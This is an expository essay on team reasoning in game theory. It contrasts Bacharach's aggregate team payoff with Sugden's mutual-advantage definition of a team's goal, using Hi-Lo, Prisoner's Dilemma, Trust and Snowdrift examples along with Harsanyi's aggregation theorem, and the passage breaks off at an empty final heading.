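# Mutual advantage and aggregate payoff as definitions of a team's goal

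## Team reasoning and the need for a team goal

Team reasoning is a theory of how people choose when the result depends on what several of them do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, usually assumes that each person asks "What should I do?", given what she expects the others to do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does her own part in it. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, the economist Robert Sugden (2014) traces the idea to David Hodgson, who used it in 1967 in an argument about utilitarianism. Sugden brought it into game theory in the early 1990s, and Michael Bacharach later gave it its fullest game-theoretic form. Sugden and Bacharach agree on the question a team reasoner asks but disagree on what makes one answer better than another, which matters once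 the members of the group want different things.

### The Hi-Lo game

*Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) opens with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo at the same time, without talking. If both choose Hi they get 2 each, if both choose Lo they get 1 each, and if their choices differ they get nothing.

| | Column plays Hi | Column plays Lo |
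|---|---|---|
| Row plays Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff of the player who picks the column. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player, and it need not be money. On the usual reading, it reflects everything the player cares about in the outcome, including how well the other player does if she is generous. Sugden reads it more narrowly, as a measure of her own interests as she judges them, but the difference does not matter in Hi-Lo.

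A strategy is one player's plan of action, here Hi or Lo, and a profile is a joint action, with one strategy for each player. In the profile (Hi, Lo), Row plays Hi and Column plays Lo. A player's best response is the strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff, given her beliefs about what the others will do. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so that nobody could gain by changing her own choice alone. Hi-Lo has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo), and a third in which each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. The move from (Lo, Lo) to (Hi, Hi) is a Pareto improvement because both players gain. A player's maximin payoff is the highest payoff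 she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In Hi-Lo it is 0, because whichever strategy she chooses, the other player may choose the other one. If players may randomize, it rises to 2/3.

Almost everybody thinks that Hi is the right choice here, but best-response reasoning does not lead to it. Suppose Row believes that Column will play Hi with probability *p*. Row's expected payoff is then 2*p* from Hi and 1 − *p* from Lo, so Hi is better if *p* is above one third. Row can only arrive at a value for *p* by thinking about Column, who should likewise play Hi if she thinks it likely enough that Row will, and Lo if she does not. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid chain of steps leads from the players' rationality to Hi, even if their rationality is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on). Among rational players,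 a shared expectation of either Hi or Lo would sustain itself.

Row might try to break the circle by reasoning that, since she has no idea what Column will do, each choice has a probability of one half. Hi then has an expected payoff of 1, against ½ for Lo, so she plays Hi. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reply that Column can follow this argument too. She would expect Row to play Hi and would certainly play Hi in response, so Row was wrong to assume even odds. The fact that (Hi, Hi) is the conspicuous outcome doesn't help either. It gives Row a reason to play Hi only if she already has reason to think Column will act on it, which is what she was trying to establish. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding an axiom that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever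 there is one. This gives the right answer but does not explain it, and they regarded it as a stopgap.

Karpus and Radzvilas cite experiments in which real players chose Hi over 90% of the time. A match on Hi paid 10, and a match on Lo paid 9 in one version and 1 in the other. This is good evidence that best-response reasoning among ideally rational players doesn't fully explain how people choose. It is much weaker evidence for team reasoning, because theories of imperfect rationality also predict Hi. A player who assumes that her partner picks at random will play Hi, and so will a player who assumes that her partner thinks in that way. Gold and Sugden object that these explanations need some failure of rationality to account for players' success in one of the easiest possible games.

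### How team reasoning selects Hi

Gold and Sugden write team reasoning out as an argument with explicit premises. *S* is a group of people, *U* is a function that gives every outcome a value for the group, and *A* is a profile:

1. We are the members of *S*.
2. Each of us identifies with *S*, that is, thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. Each of us wants the value of *U* to be as high as possible.
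4. *A*, and no other profile, gives *U* its highest value.

The conclusion is that each of us should choose her part of *A*. In Hi-Lo the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so we can naturally let *U* equal that common payoff. (Hi, Hi) then ranks highest, so each player should play Hi. This reasoning avoids the circularity because the players now compare four profiles instead of each comparing two strategies, and Row can rank profiles without predicting what Column will do. She must still be able to rely on premise 2. If Column does not think of the two of them as a unit, the argument does not work as stated.

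Hi-Lo shows that team reasoning is different from altruism. Economists often keep the usual reasoning and give the players more public-spirited preferences, which Gold and Sugden call payoff transformation. But replacing each player's payoff in every cell of Hi-Lo with the team's payoff leaves the table unchanged, with both equilibria intact. Gold and Colman make the point general by letting each player put a weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on her partner's. Since the two payoffs are equal in every cell, the weighted average is the same whatever λ is. For the same reason, adding a dislike of inequality makes no difference.

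The same gap can open in games where the players' interests do conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Gold and Sugden take a version where joint cooperation gives each player 8, joint defection gives each 6, and a lone defector gets 10 while her partner gets 0. If both players care only about the average of the two payoffs, joint cooperation is worth 8 to each, joint defection 6, and a mixed result 5. Cooperation is then the best response to cooperation, but defection is still the best response to defection, so the game has in effect become Hi-Lo. (This depends on the numbers. If joint cooperation gives each player 2, joint defection 1, and a mixed result 3 and 0, then players who care about the average should cooperate whatever they expect the other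 to do, and changing their preferences is enough to make them cooperate.) Hi-Lo calls for a change in who is choosing, which Gold and Sugden call an agency transformation.

That claim needs a qualification, because a less ordinary kind of payoff can produce the same result. If each player values a profile by the best team payoff still possible given her own strategy, then Hi is worth 2 and Lo is worth 1 whatever her partner does, so ordinary best-response reasoning picks Hi. Such preferences match the recommendations of team reasoning whenever a single profile is best for the group, but, like team reasoning, they presuppose some measure of what is best for the group.

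### Why payoffs do not simply add up

The four premises do not specify *U*. In Hi-Lo it follows directly from the players' equal payoffs, but in most games it does not, so a team reasoner needs a standard, the team goal, for judging which profile is best for the group. The obvious candidate is the sum of the members' payoffs, or their average, which ranks the profiles of any given game in the same order.

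The difficulty lies in what payoff numbers mean. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, they represent one person's preferences, including her preferences among gambles. If Row's payoffs in Hi-Lo are 2, 1 and 0, she is indifferent between a sure match on Lo and an even chance of a match on Hi or no match. Payoffs of 25, 15 and 5 would represent the same preferences. In general, if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does *au* + *c*, where *a* is any positive number and *c* is any number. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

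This is harmless for one person's choices, but not when payoffs are added across people, as Karpus and Radzvilas show with the second Prisoner's Dilemma above. They multiply Row's payoffs by 3 and add 1 to Column's, which leaves both players' preferences unchanged.

| Profile | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Sum | Rescaled payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 6, 3 | 9 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 | 9, 1 | 10 |
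| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |

A team that maximizes the sum of payoffs should have both players cooperate under the original numbers. Under the rescaled ones, it should have Column cooperate while Row defects, which is Column's worst outcome in the game. Only the multiplication changed which outcome has the highest total, since adding 1 to all of Column's payoffs raises every total by 1 and cannot change their order. A sum therefore needs an exchange rate, the weight it gives to a unit of one player's payoff relative to a unit of the other's. In this game, joint cooperation has the highest total as long as a unit of Row's original payoff counts for more than half, and less than twice, as much as a unit of Column's.

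The players' preferences do not fix that rate. Choosing one requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another, and economists have long disagreed about whether such judgements make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", and contrasts it with Amartya Sen's argument that a planner who ranks social alternatives may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare, and may even need them. Karpus and Radzvilas do not rule the comparisons out, but they argue that anyone who adds payoffs has gone beyond the standard theory and may need a separate justification. The issue does not arise in Hi-Lo, because (Hi, Hi) is best for both players and has the highest total at any exchange rate.

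### When people reason as a team, and what the team wants

Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, distinguish two questions that a full theory has to answer: when people reason as members of a team, and what they try to achieve when they do. They describe three views on the first question. Bacharach thinks it depends on framing, and that a person comes to see the situation as a problem "for us" through a psychological process she does not control. Sugden thinks a person may choose to reason as a team member, perhaps only with some assurance that the others are doing the same, but that rationality cannot assess this choice. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought rationality could assess it, and that a person should act as part of whatever unit best serves her personal goals.

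The dispute over mutual advantage and aggregate payoff is about what a team is trying to achieve, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about when teams form. There are three main positions. For Bacharach, the team ranks profiles by a team payoff, usually illustrated by the sum of the members' payoffs. For Sugden, the team seeks a profile that benefits every member. For Karpus and Radzvilas, the team maximizes the smallest relative gain among its members, where a member's relative gain is their gain as a share of the most they could have gained in the game.

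In Hi-Lo the sum is 4 for (Hi, Hi) and 2 for (Lo, Lo), and the smallest relative gain is 100% and 50% respectively, so both standards select Hi. Sugden's standard also admits Lo. He measures benefit relative to the maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee on her own, which is 0 here, so a player who gets 1 from (Lo, Lo) has benefited. Sugden accepts this result because much real cooperation consists in following conventions, such as those about who gives way on the road, that may well not be the best possible. Gold and Colman regard it as a loss, because the theory's original appeal was that it gave team reasoners an argument for Hi, and they leave Sugden's version out of their defence of team reasoning. Distinguishing the sum from the smallest relative gain would take a game in which one player's gain comes at the other's expense.

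## Bacharach's account: the team ranks outcomes by a team payoff

Michael Bacharach models a team as an agent with its own payoffs. Bacharach (1999) uses the term "objective function" for the function that gives each profile a number, the team payoff. This function is the *U* in Gold and Sugden's premises. Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case of a team with one member.

Bacharach needs numbers, and not just a ranking from best to worst, because a team reasoner may not know whether her partner is one too. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, works this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player comes to see the game as a problem "for us" with probability ω, and otherwise defects. Let *u*C be the team payoff when both cooperate, *u*D when both defect, and *u*F when only one defects. If the plan is that team reasoners cooperate, the team's expected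 payoff is

ω²*u*C + 2ω(1 − ω)*u*F + (1 − ω)²*u*D.

If the plan is that everyone defects, the expected team payoff is *u*D. When *u*F is at least as high as *u*D, cooperating is the better plan however small ω is, so a team reasoner should cooperate even if she has little assurance that her partner will. When *u*F is lower, cooperating is better only if ω is high enough. For instance, ω has to be above two thirds if the team payoffs are 1 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint defection and −1 for a lone defection. The theory's predictions therefore depend on how the team values outcomes that are good for one member and bad for the other.

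### The Paretian condition

Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice*, published posthumously in 2006, discusses how the team payoff should relate to the members' payoffs. His minimum is the Paretian condition, which says that the team prefers one profile to another if the first is better for some member and worse for none. Gold points out that Bacharach offered this condition as a testable hypothesis about people who identify with a group, and that he placed no conceptual constraints on what a team may want.

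In Hi-Lo the condition is enough to identify the team's best outcome, since (Hi, Hi) is better for both players than any other outcome. It is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Karpus and Radzvilas use, where joint cooperation (C, C) gives each player 2, joint defection (D, D) gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The four profiles make six pairs, and the condition ranks only one of them, placing (C, C) above (D, D). In each of the other pairs, moving from one profile to the other makes one player better off and the other worse off. Listing Row's choice first, this means that (C, C), (D, C) or (C, D) could be the team's best outcome. A team that weighted Row's payoff a thousand times as heavily as Column's would satisfy the condition and rank (D, C) highest.

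Bacharach saw that a team would need something more in such cases. In a later handbook chapter, Gold quotes his conjecture that, when the members know nothing about each other beyond the bare game, the team payoff will embody "principles of fairness such as those of Nash's axiomatic bargaining theory". John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem is the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains, where each player's gain is measured from what she would get without an agreement. If joint defection is what happens without an agreement, (C, C) gives each player a gain of 1, for a product of 1, while a lone defection is excluded because it leaves one player worse off than no agreement. Multiplying Row's payoffs by 3 triples every product, and adding 1 to Column's payoffs doesn't change her gains, so Nash's solution needs no exchange rate between the two players.

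According to Gold, Bacharach's 1999 article used the mean of the members' payoffs as the team payoff in an illustrative example, and Alessandra Smerilli later did the same. Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose tested team reasoning in the laboratory, starting from another of Bacharach's suggestions, that team reasoners aim for outcomes better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. They noted that in their games these outcomes also had the highest total payoff, so a player who chose them could have been pursuing either goal. Karpus and Radzvilas are right to say that this literature uses the sum of payoffs "merely as an example". The sum probably appeals because it ranks every pair of profiles, including the five that the Paretian condition leaves unranked.

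### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

There is a much better argument for the sum than convenience. It comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and it concerns how a society should rank its options, but it applies equally well to a team. It has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory.
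2. The team's preferences among the same gambles obey it too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the team.

It follows that the team payoff is a weighted sum of the members' payoffs, plus a constant. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, give conditions for the weights to be positive and unique. They are all positive if the team also prefers any gamble that is better for some member and worse for none. They are unique up to a common factor if, for each member, there are two gambles that she ranks differently and everyone else ranks equally.

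It is not obvious why adding should come out of premises that do not mention it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof with very little mathematics, and the Prisoner's Dilemma above happens to suit their method. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In one, both players cooperate on heads and both defect on tails. In the other, only Row defects on heads and only Column defects on tails. Each player expects 1½ from either toss, so both are indifferent, and so must the team be. Since the team values a gamble at its expected team payoff, it follows that

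*U*(C, C) + *U*(D, D) = *U*(D, C) + *U*(C, D).

The sum of payoffs passes this test, because 4 + 2 = 3 + 3. If the team payoff were instead the payoff of whichever member does worse, the left side would be 2 + 1 and the right side 0 + 0, so this team goal violates at least one of the premises.

The general proof uses the same device. Measure each member's payoff on a scale from 0 at her worst outcome to 1 at her best, and let the team payoff be 0 when both are at their worst. Write *U*(*a*, *b*) for the team payoff when the first member gets *a* and the second gets *b*. A pair of coin tosses like those above shows that *U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*). Now the first member is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and having a probability *a* of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If the second member is at her worst either way, nobody minds which of these happens, so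 *U*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *U*(1, 0). The same goes for the second member. Putting the pieces together gives

*U*(*a*, *b*) = *wa* + *vb*,

where *w* is *U*(1, 0) and *v* is *U*(0, 1). The weight on the first member's payoff is thus the value that the team puts on her having her best outcome while the other has her worst. The team has to bring that judgement to the theorem. It doesn't get it from the theorem.

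The result still matters for the Prisoner's Dilemma if the team treats the two players alike. (D, C) and (C, D) then have the same team payoff, and by the coin-toss equation it is exactly halfway between the payoffs of joint cooperation and joint defection. So *u*F is above *u*D, and a team reasoner in Bacharach's sense should cooperate whatever the value of ω. In Gold and Sugden's version of the game, by contrast, the average payoff is lower when only one player defects than when both do, and cooperating is the better plan only if ω is above one half.

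### How good are the premises?

The assumption about individual members adds the least, because game theorists already make it when they write payoffs in the cells. It consists of four axioms: a person can compare any two gambles; her preferences are transitive; mixing the same third gamble into both of two options doesn't change which she prefers; and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Real people sometimes violate these axioms, and the first may be too strong. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work on aggregating the preferences of people who cannot rank every pair of options.

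Amartya Sen objected that payoffs constructed to predict someone's choices among gambles need not measure how well off she is. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the point with cubes. If a player's benefit is the cube of her payoff, joint cooperation yields a total benefit of 8 + 8 = 16, while (D, C) yields 27 + 0 = 27. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, and a team that obeys the premises and weights the payoffs equally still picks joint cooperation, but it no longer maximizes the total benefit to its members. Suppose, however, that someone is indifferent between *B* for certain and a gamble with one chance in three of *A* and two in three of *C*. John Broome replies that it is natural to say that moving from *B* up to *A* is worth twice as much to her as moving from *C* up to *B*, because one chance of the former balances two of the latter. One could instead measure benefit by the cube of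 this quantity, just as one could measure weight by the cube of kilograms, but that would be odd. This seems a fair defence of the ordinary scale, though an appeal to naturalness is weaker than a proof.

Bacharach accepts the premise of expected utility theory for the team, since his team reasoners maximize an expected team payoff. The economist Peter Diamond challenged this premise in 1967, in the best-known objection to the theorem. Suppose the team regards (D, C) and (C, D) as equally good. By expected utility theory, a coin toss between them is then exactly as good as either one. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives each person a fair chance, whereas picking (D, C) outright gives Column no chance. Anyone who agrees must reject the axiom about mixing in a third gamble.

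Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by describing the outcomes more fully. If an outcome includes the procedure that led to it, then getting 0 after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from getting 0 because the team decided it that way. The toss can then be better than either sure thing without violating expected utility theory, and the weighted sum can be kept. But the payoffs in the original table are no longer enough to work out what the team should do. And since fairness enters through the members' views, a team whose members didn't care about fairness presumably wouldn't care about it either.

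An egalitarian might also object to the unanimity premise. In the comparison of coin tosses above, one toss always leaves the players equal and the other always leaves somebody with 0, yet the premise requires the team to be indifferent between them because each member is. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that equality of prospects and equality of results can conflict. Here both tosses give equal prospects, but only one gives equal results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who respect unanimity about outcomes but not about gambles. Bacharach's Paretian condition is a condition on outcomes, so somebody can accept it, and accept that the team maximizes an expected team payoff, without accepting Harsanyi's unanimity premise or being committed to a sum. Nash's product of gains, which Bacharach had in mind as a possible source of fairness,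 is not a weighted sum.

The theorem also tacitly assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to an agent with several principals, flags this as a caveat. Suppose the players could let the weather decide who defects, with Row alone defecting if it rains and Column alone if it stays dry. Row is 80% sure of rain, and Column is 80% sure of a dry day. Each expects 2.4 from this bet, against 2 from joint cooperation, so both prefer the bet. Yet a team that weights them equally gets a total of 3 from the bet in any weather and 4 from joint cooperation. Both players prefer the bet only because they disagree about the weather. Fleurbaey and colleagues report that, in general, if people's tastes differ enough for the weights to be unique, the team can respect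 all unanimous preferences only if everyone has the same probabilities. In a small game with known payoffs there may be little to disagree about, so this is a serious problem mainly for teams that face an uncertain world.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

Even if all of this can be overcome, the team still needs weights, and the scale problem arises again: tripling Row's payoffs and adding 1 to Column's moved the highest total from (C, C) to (D, C). Harsanyi's theorem offers a correction. If Row's payoffs triple, her weight should fall to a third. The weighted totals are then 5 for (C, C), 4 for each lone defection and 3 for (D, D), which restores the original order. But this only works if the weights on the old scale are already known. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) puts it, the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights, and no such theorem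 could unless the units of the payoffs were meaningful.

One way to fix the units is to put every player on a scale from 0 for her worst outcome in the game to 1 for her best, and then add. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. On these scales joint cooperation totals 4/3, each lone defection 1 and joint defection 2/3, and rescaling the original payoffs doesn't change these totals. But the exchange rate between the players' payoffs now depends on what other outcomes the game contains. Suppose Row gains another option that could give her 12 and Column 0. Row's 2 from joint cooperation falls from 2/3 to 1/6 on her scale, so joint cooperation totals only 5/6. It now ranks below (C, D), where Row gets nothing and the total is still 1, although neither player's payoff in either profile has changed.

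Harsanyi's own answer was a thought experiment in which an observer imagines that she has an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's preferences as well as her circumstances. If the observer's preferences obey expected utility theory, and she defers to each member's preferences when she imagines being that member, she will rank outcomes by the members' average payoff. This turns a comparison between two people into a choice for one person, such as whether she would rather be Row in (C, C) or Column in (D, C). Mongin and Pivato doubt that anybody can do this properly, because Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them. They also cite an old worry that the observer's own attitude to risk will affect her ranking, so that different observers may reach different answers. The second difficulty is perhaps more damaging for team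 reasoning, because the members have to work out the same best profile separately. If Row and Column arrive at different exchange rates, they may play their parts in different profiles.

Payoffs often come in a common unit, such as pounds or points in a joint task. Nobody is then free to triple Row's numbers, because that would mean she had received three times as much money or scored three times as many points. If the team simply wants a high score, adding up the points is the right measure. A total in pounds is also well defined, but it may not track how good the outcome is for the players, and a pound may matter more to one than to the other. Karpus and Radzvilas describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in pounds between a pure altruist and someone who dislikes unequal shares. Once the payoffs reflect what the two players actually want, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and joint cooperation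 is its only Nash equilibrium.

Some economists think the reluctance to compare different people's utilities has gone too far. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons on grounds of common sense, theory and practical need. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice, which could serve as the same unit for everyone. The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks biological and cultural evolution gave people the ability to compare being one person in one situation with being somebody else in another, which helps them agree on how to share the gains from cooperation. If so, members of the same community may well share an exchange rate that they apply without much thought. That would be enough for two neighbours to settle on the same profile, but it would not show that their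 rate was correct, and players from different communities might not share a rate.

Being able to compare members' payoffs does not by itself give a team reason to maximize their sum. The team could instead try to raise the lowest payoff, or use the version of Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage that applies when payoffs are comparable. Justifying the sum still requires Harsanyi's premises or similar ones.

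### Collective interest and common interests

Sugden also objects that promoting the collective interest of a team, as if it were one large person, differs from promoting the interests its members share. This objection does not depend on these measurement difficulties. He illustrates the difference with his Trust Game. Player A can hold, which gives both players 0, or send, which invests one unit in something that will produce a surplus. If A sends, player B can return A's investment and split the surplus, so that each gets 2, or keep everything, which leaves A with −1 and B with 5.

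Suppose the units are comparable, so the team can add them. The total is 4 whether B returns or keeps, so a team that maximizes the sum is indifferent between the two. If keeping were worth 6 to B, the team would want A to send and B to keep. This is hard to see as something A and B achieve together for their common benefit, because A would have done better by staying out. The sum doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided or on whether each member gains by taking part.

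Bacharach could accept the description but deny that it is an objection. He thought that identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for the cause, and a theory that ruled out a loss to any member could not explain this. His theory is about the psychology of people who think of themselves as "us", and they may want things for the group that harm some of its members. Sugden wants a theory of how people cooperate for mutual advantage, which he takes to require that nobody end up worse off, by their own judgment, for having reasoned as a member of the team.

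## Sugden's account: the team seeks a benefit for every member

Sugden's early work on team reasoning was closer to Bacharach's than his later work is. *Thinking as a Team* (Sugden 1993) begins with the fact that thousands of people voluntarily pay for public goods and charitable ventures, which is hard to explain by self-interest. In that article, as in Bacharach's theory, team members are rational enough to work out separately which profile is best for the group. Gold reports that in 2000 Sugden described preferences as relative to a unit of agency, so that a person could have one set of preferences as an individual and another as a team member. He added that a team member needs some confidence that the others see themselves as members too.

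Sugden later dropped the shared ranking. Sugden (2011), in *Mutual advantage, conventions and team reasoning*, presents economic and social life as a scheme of cooperation instead of a contest for position. His 2014 article develops and partly corrects the ideas he sketched there. A team reasoner now looks for a profile that benefits everybody in the group and that she can expect the others to follow, instead of the profile that is best for the group. This account is partly continuous with his earlier one. Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, an article about his 2018 book of the same name, describes even the 1993 theory as one in which people play their parts in mutually beneficial practices if others do the same.

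### Benefit compared with what?

In a two-player game, Sugden calls a profile a mutually beneficial practice if it gives each player more than her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself. That is, *u*ᵢ(*s*\*) > *m*ᵢ for both players, where *u*ᵢ(*s*\*) is player *i*'s payoff from the profile *s*\* and *m*ᵢ is her maximin payoff.

The test compares each player's payoffs only with her own other payoffs, so it avoids the measurement problems of a sum and requires no exchange rate between players. As long as the players don't randomize (Sugden sets that possibility aside), only the order of each player's payoffs matters, not the size of the differences between them. Any change to Row's numbers that preserves their order leaves the set of mutually beneficial practices unchanged.

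A definition of cooperation should also distinguish it from behaviour that is merely stable. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, use the game Hawk-Dove to show that several philosophical accounts of joint intention have trouble making this distinction. Two people want the same resource. If both play dove, they share it and get 2 each. If one plays hawk, she gets 3 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight and get −5 each. One player taking everything while the other backs down is a Nash equilibrium, and custom may make it perfectly predictable, but the two are hardly acting together. Sugden's later definition correctly excludes this case. Playing dove guarantees a player at least 0, so one who backs down and gets 0 has gained nothing, and only sharing is a mutually beneficial practice.

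Sugden uses the maximin payoff as the baseline because a player can secure it without cooperating with anyone. He compares it to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people have only what they can get for themselves. Another possible baseline is the payoff that self-interested players would end up with. Bacharach used something like it when he suggested that people are more likely to identify with a group if some profile is better for all of them than a Nash equilibrium. Sugden objects that using this second baseline treats individual reasoning as the norm and team reasoning as an extra, needed only when the norm fails.

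His example is an ordinary purchase. A baker can hand over a loaf or keep it. If she keeps it, both she and the customer get 0. If she hands it over, the customer can pay, which gives each 2, or run off. Running off gives each −1, because the baker loses out and the customer risks punishment. Two self-interested people would make the trade in equilibrium, so it brings no benefit relative to the equilibrium, but both gain 2 relative to their maximin payoffs of 0. Sugden wants to allow that a baker and a customer may each intend the other's benefit as well as their own, even though selfish people would have acted the same way.

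When one player can threaten the other, maximin has the odd consequence that a robbery can count as a mutually beneficial practice. Suppose a robber can shoot a passer-by whatever she does. She gets 0 if she keeps her wallet and is unharmed, −1 if she only loses the wallet, and −10 if he shoots her. The robber gets 1 if he takes the wallet and 0 otherwise. Her maximin payoff is −10, so she counts as benefiting if she hands over the wallet and survives, and the robber benefits too.

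Sugden mentions a second reading of the baseline that would avoid this result. The rules of a game can list only what people may rightfully do, rather than everything they are able to do. In a model of trade, a person's maximin payoff would then be the value of keeping what she already owns. If the rules exclude shooting, the passer-by can guarantee herself 0, and the robbery no longer qualifies. This seems the better reading, but it requires settling who has a right to what before applying the definition.

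### The Snowdrift Game

With more than two players, a profile can be good for everyone even though some contribute nothing. Sugden illustrates this with three drivers, A, B and C, whose cars are stuck in the same snowdrift. Each has a shovel, and digging out one car clears the way for all three. Digging lowers the diggers' combined payoff by 6, split equally among them, and every driver gains 4 if anybody digs. A driver who waits is sure of getting at least 0, which is her maximin payoff.

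| Who digs | Payoffs (A, B, C) | Total | Mutually beneficial practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | Yes |
| A and B | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | No |
| A alone | −2, 4, 4 | 6 | No |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |

The game has eight profiles, and the four not in the table differ from those in it only in which drivers dig. If anyone digs, the drivers gain 12 between them and lose 6 by digging, so seven of the eight profiles have a total of 6. A team that maximizes the sum has no reason to prefer sharing the work to leaving it all to A. Giving A's payoff slightly more weight would break some of the ties, but only in favor of profiles in which A doesn't dig. Not every team payoff has this problem. Nash's product of gains, measured from 0, is 8 when all three dig and 4 when two do.

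When A digs alone, she ends up below her maximin payoff. When A and B dig, all three drivers are above theirs, yet Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual. C gains from what A and B do, but they gain nothing from C. If A and B dig, each gets at least 1 whatever C does, and 1 is exactly what they get. He therefore requires two things of a mutually beneficial practice:

1. Every player gets more than her maximin payoff.
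2. Every subgroup benefits from the participation of the players outside it.

A subgroup can be anything from a single player to everyone but one. Suppose that its members play their parts in *s*\* while the outsiders may do anything, and let *v*ⱼ be the lowest payoff that member *j* could then get. The subgroup benefits from the outsiders' participation if *u*ⱼ(*s*\*) ≥ *v*ⱼ for every member and *u*ⱼ(*s*\*) > *v*ⱼ for at least one. The weak inequality always holds, since the outsiders may play their own parts in *s*\*, so the requirement is that at least one member could get less if the outsiders did something else. With two players this adds nothing to the maximin condition. A player's own part in *s*\* cannot guarantee her more than her maximin payoff, so if she gets more than that, she benefits from the other player's participation.

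The subgroup condition does not require everyone to benefit from everyone else. Suppose A's digging helped only A and B, B's helped only B and C, and C's helped only C and A. Each person would gain from only one other person's work, but digging by all three could still be a mutually beneficial practice under Sugden's conditions. Under the theory, A and B also do nothing wrong if they dig while C sits in the car. If they take C's waiting as given, they are in effect playing a two-player game in which digging together gives each of them 1 instead of 0, so it is a mutually beneficial practice for the two of them, though not for all three.

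The condition is also easier to meet than it looks. Suppose C has a third option of shovelling snow back into the gap, in which case nobody gets the 4 and C ends up with 0. A and B now depend on C not doing this, because digging gets them 1 each if C waits but −3 each if C refills the gap. All the maximin payoffs are still 0. The profile in which A and B dig and C waits therefore becomes a mutually beneficial practice, although C does no more work than before. As with the robbery, the natural response is to exclude options that nobody has a right to use.

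### From a practice to a reason to act

A definition of mutual benefit doesn't yet give anybody a reason to act. Sugden supplies one with what he calls the Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning. For a group of players and a profile *s*\*, its premises are:

1. The players have common reason to believe that *s*\* is a mutually beneficial practice.
2. They have reciprocal reason to believe that each player will do her part in *s*\*.
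3. They have reciprocal reason to believe that each player endorses this schema and acts on it.

Each player concludes that she should either do her part in *s*\* or choose another strategy that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as *s*\* would.

As Gold explains Sugden's term, a person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from propositions she accepts, using rules she accepts. Players have common reason to believe it if each has reason to believe it, each has reason to believe that the others do, and so on. Reciprocal reason to believe is similar but covers only what each player may believe about the others. If Row and Column have always cooperated, Row has reason to expect that Column will cooperate again and that Column expects the same of Row. This doesn't settle what Row herself will do, so she still has that to reason about.

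The third premise makes the schema refer to itself, which may look circular. Sugden compares it to a clause in a contract stating that the contract takes effect once both parties have signed. The first to sign has made a commitment but owes nothing until the other signs. Similarly, a player can endorse the schema by herself, but it requires nothing of her until she has reason to believe that the others endorse it too.

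A simpler rule would drop this premise and ask people to do their part in a mutually beneficial practice whenever they expect the others to do theirs. Sugden regards that as an intelligible moral rule, but thinks it leaves out the idea of acting together. In his Trust Game, B could follow the rule and return A's investment without considering why A had sent it, in which case B would not be repaying A's trust.

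Sugden claims that a player might endorse the schema and would then treat it as valid, not that it is valid. This fits his view that we cannot judge the choice to reason as a team as rational or irrational.

### Assurance and the Dilemma Game

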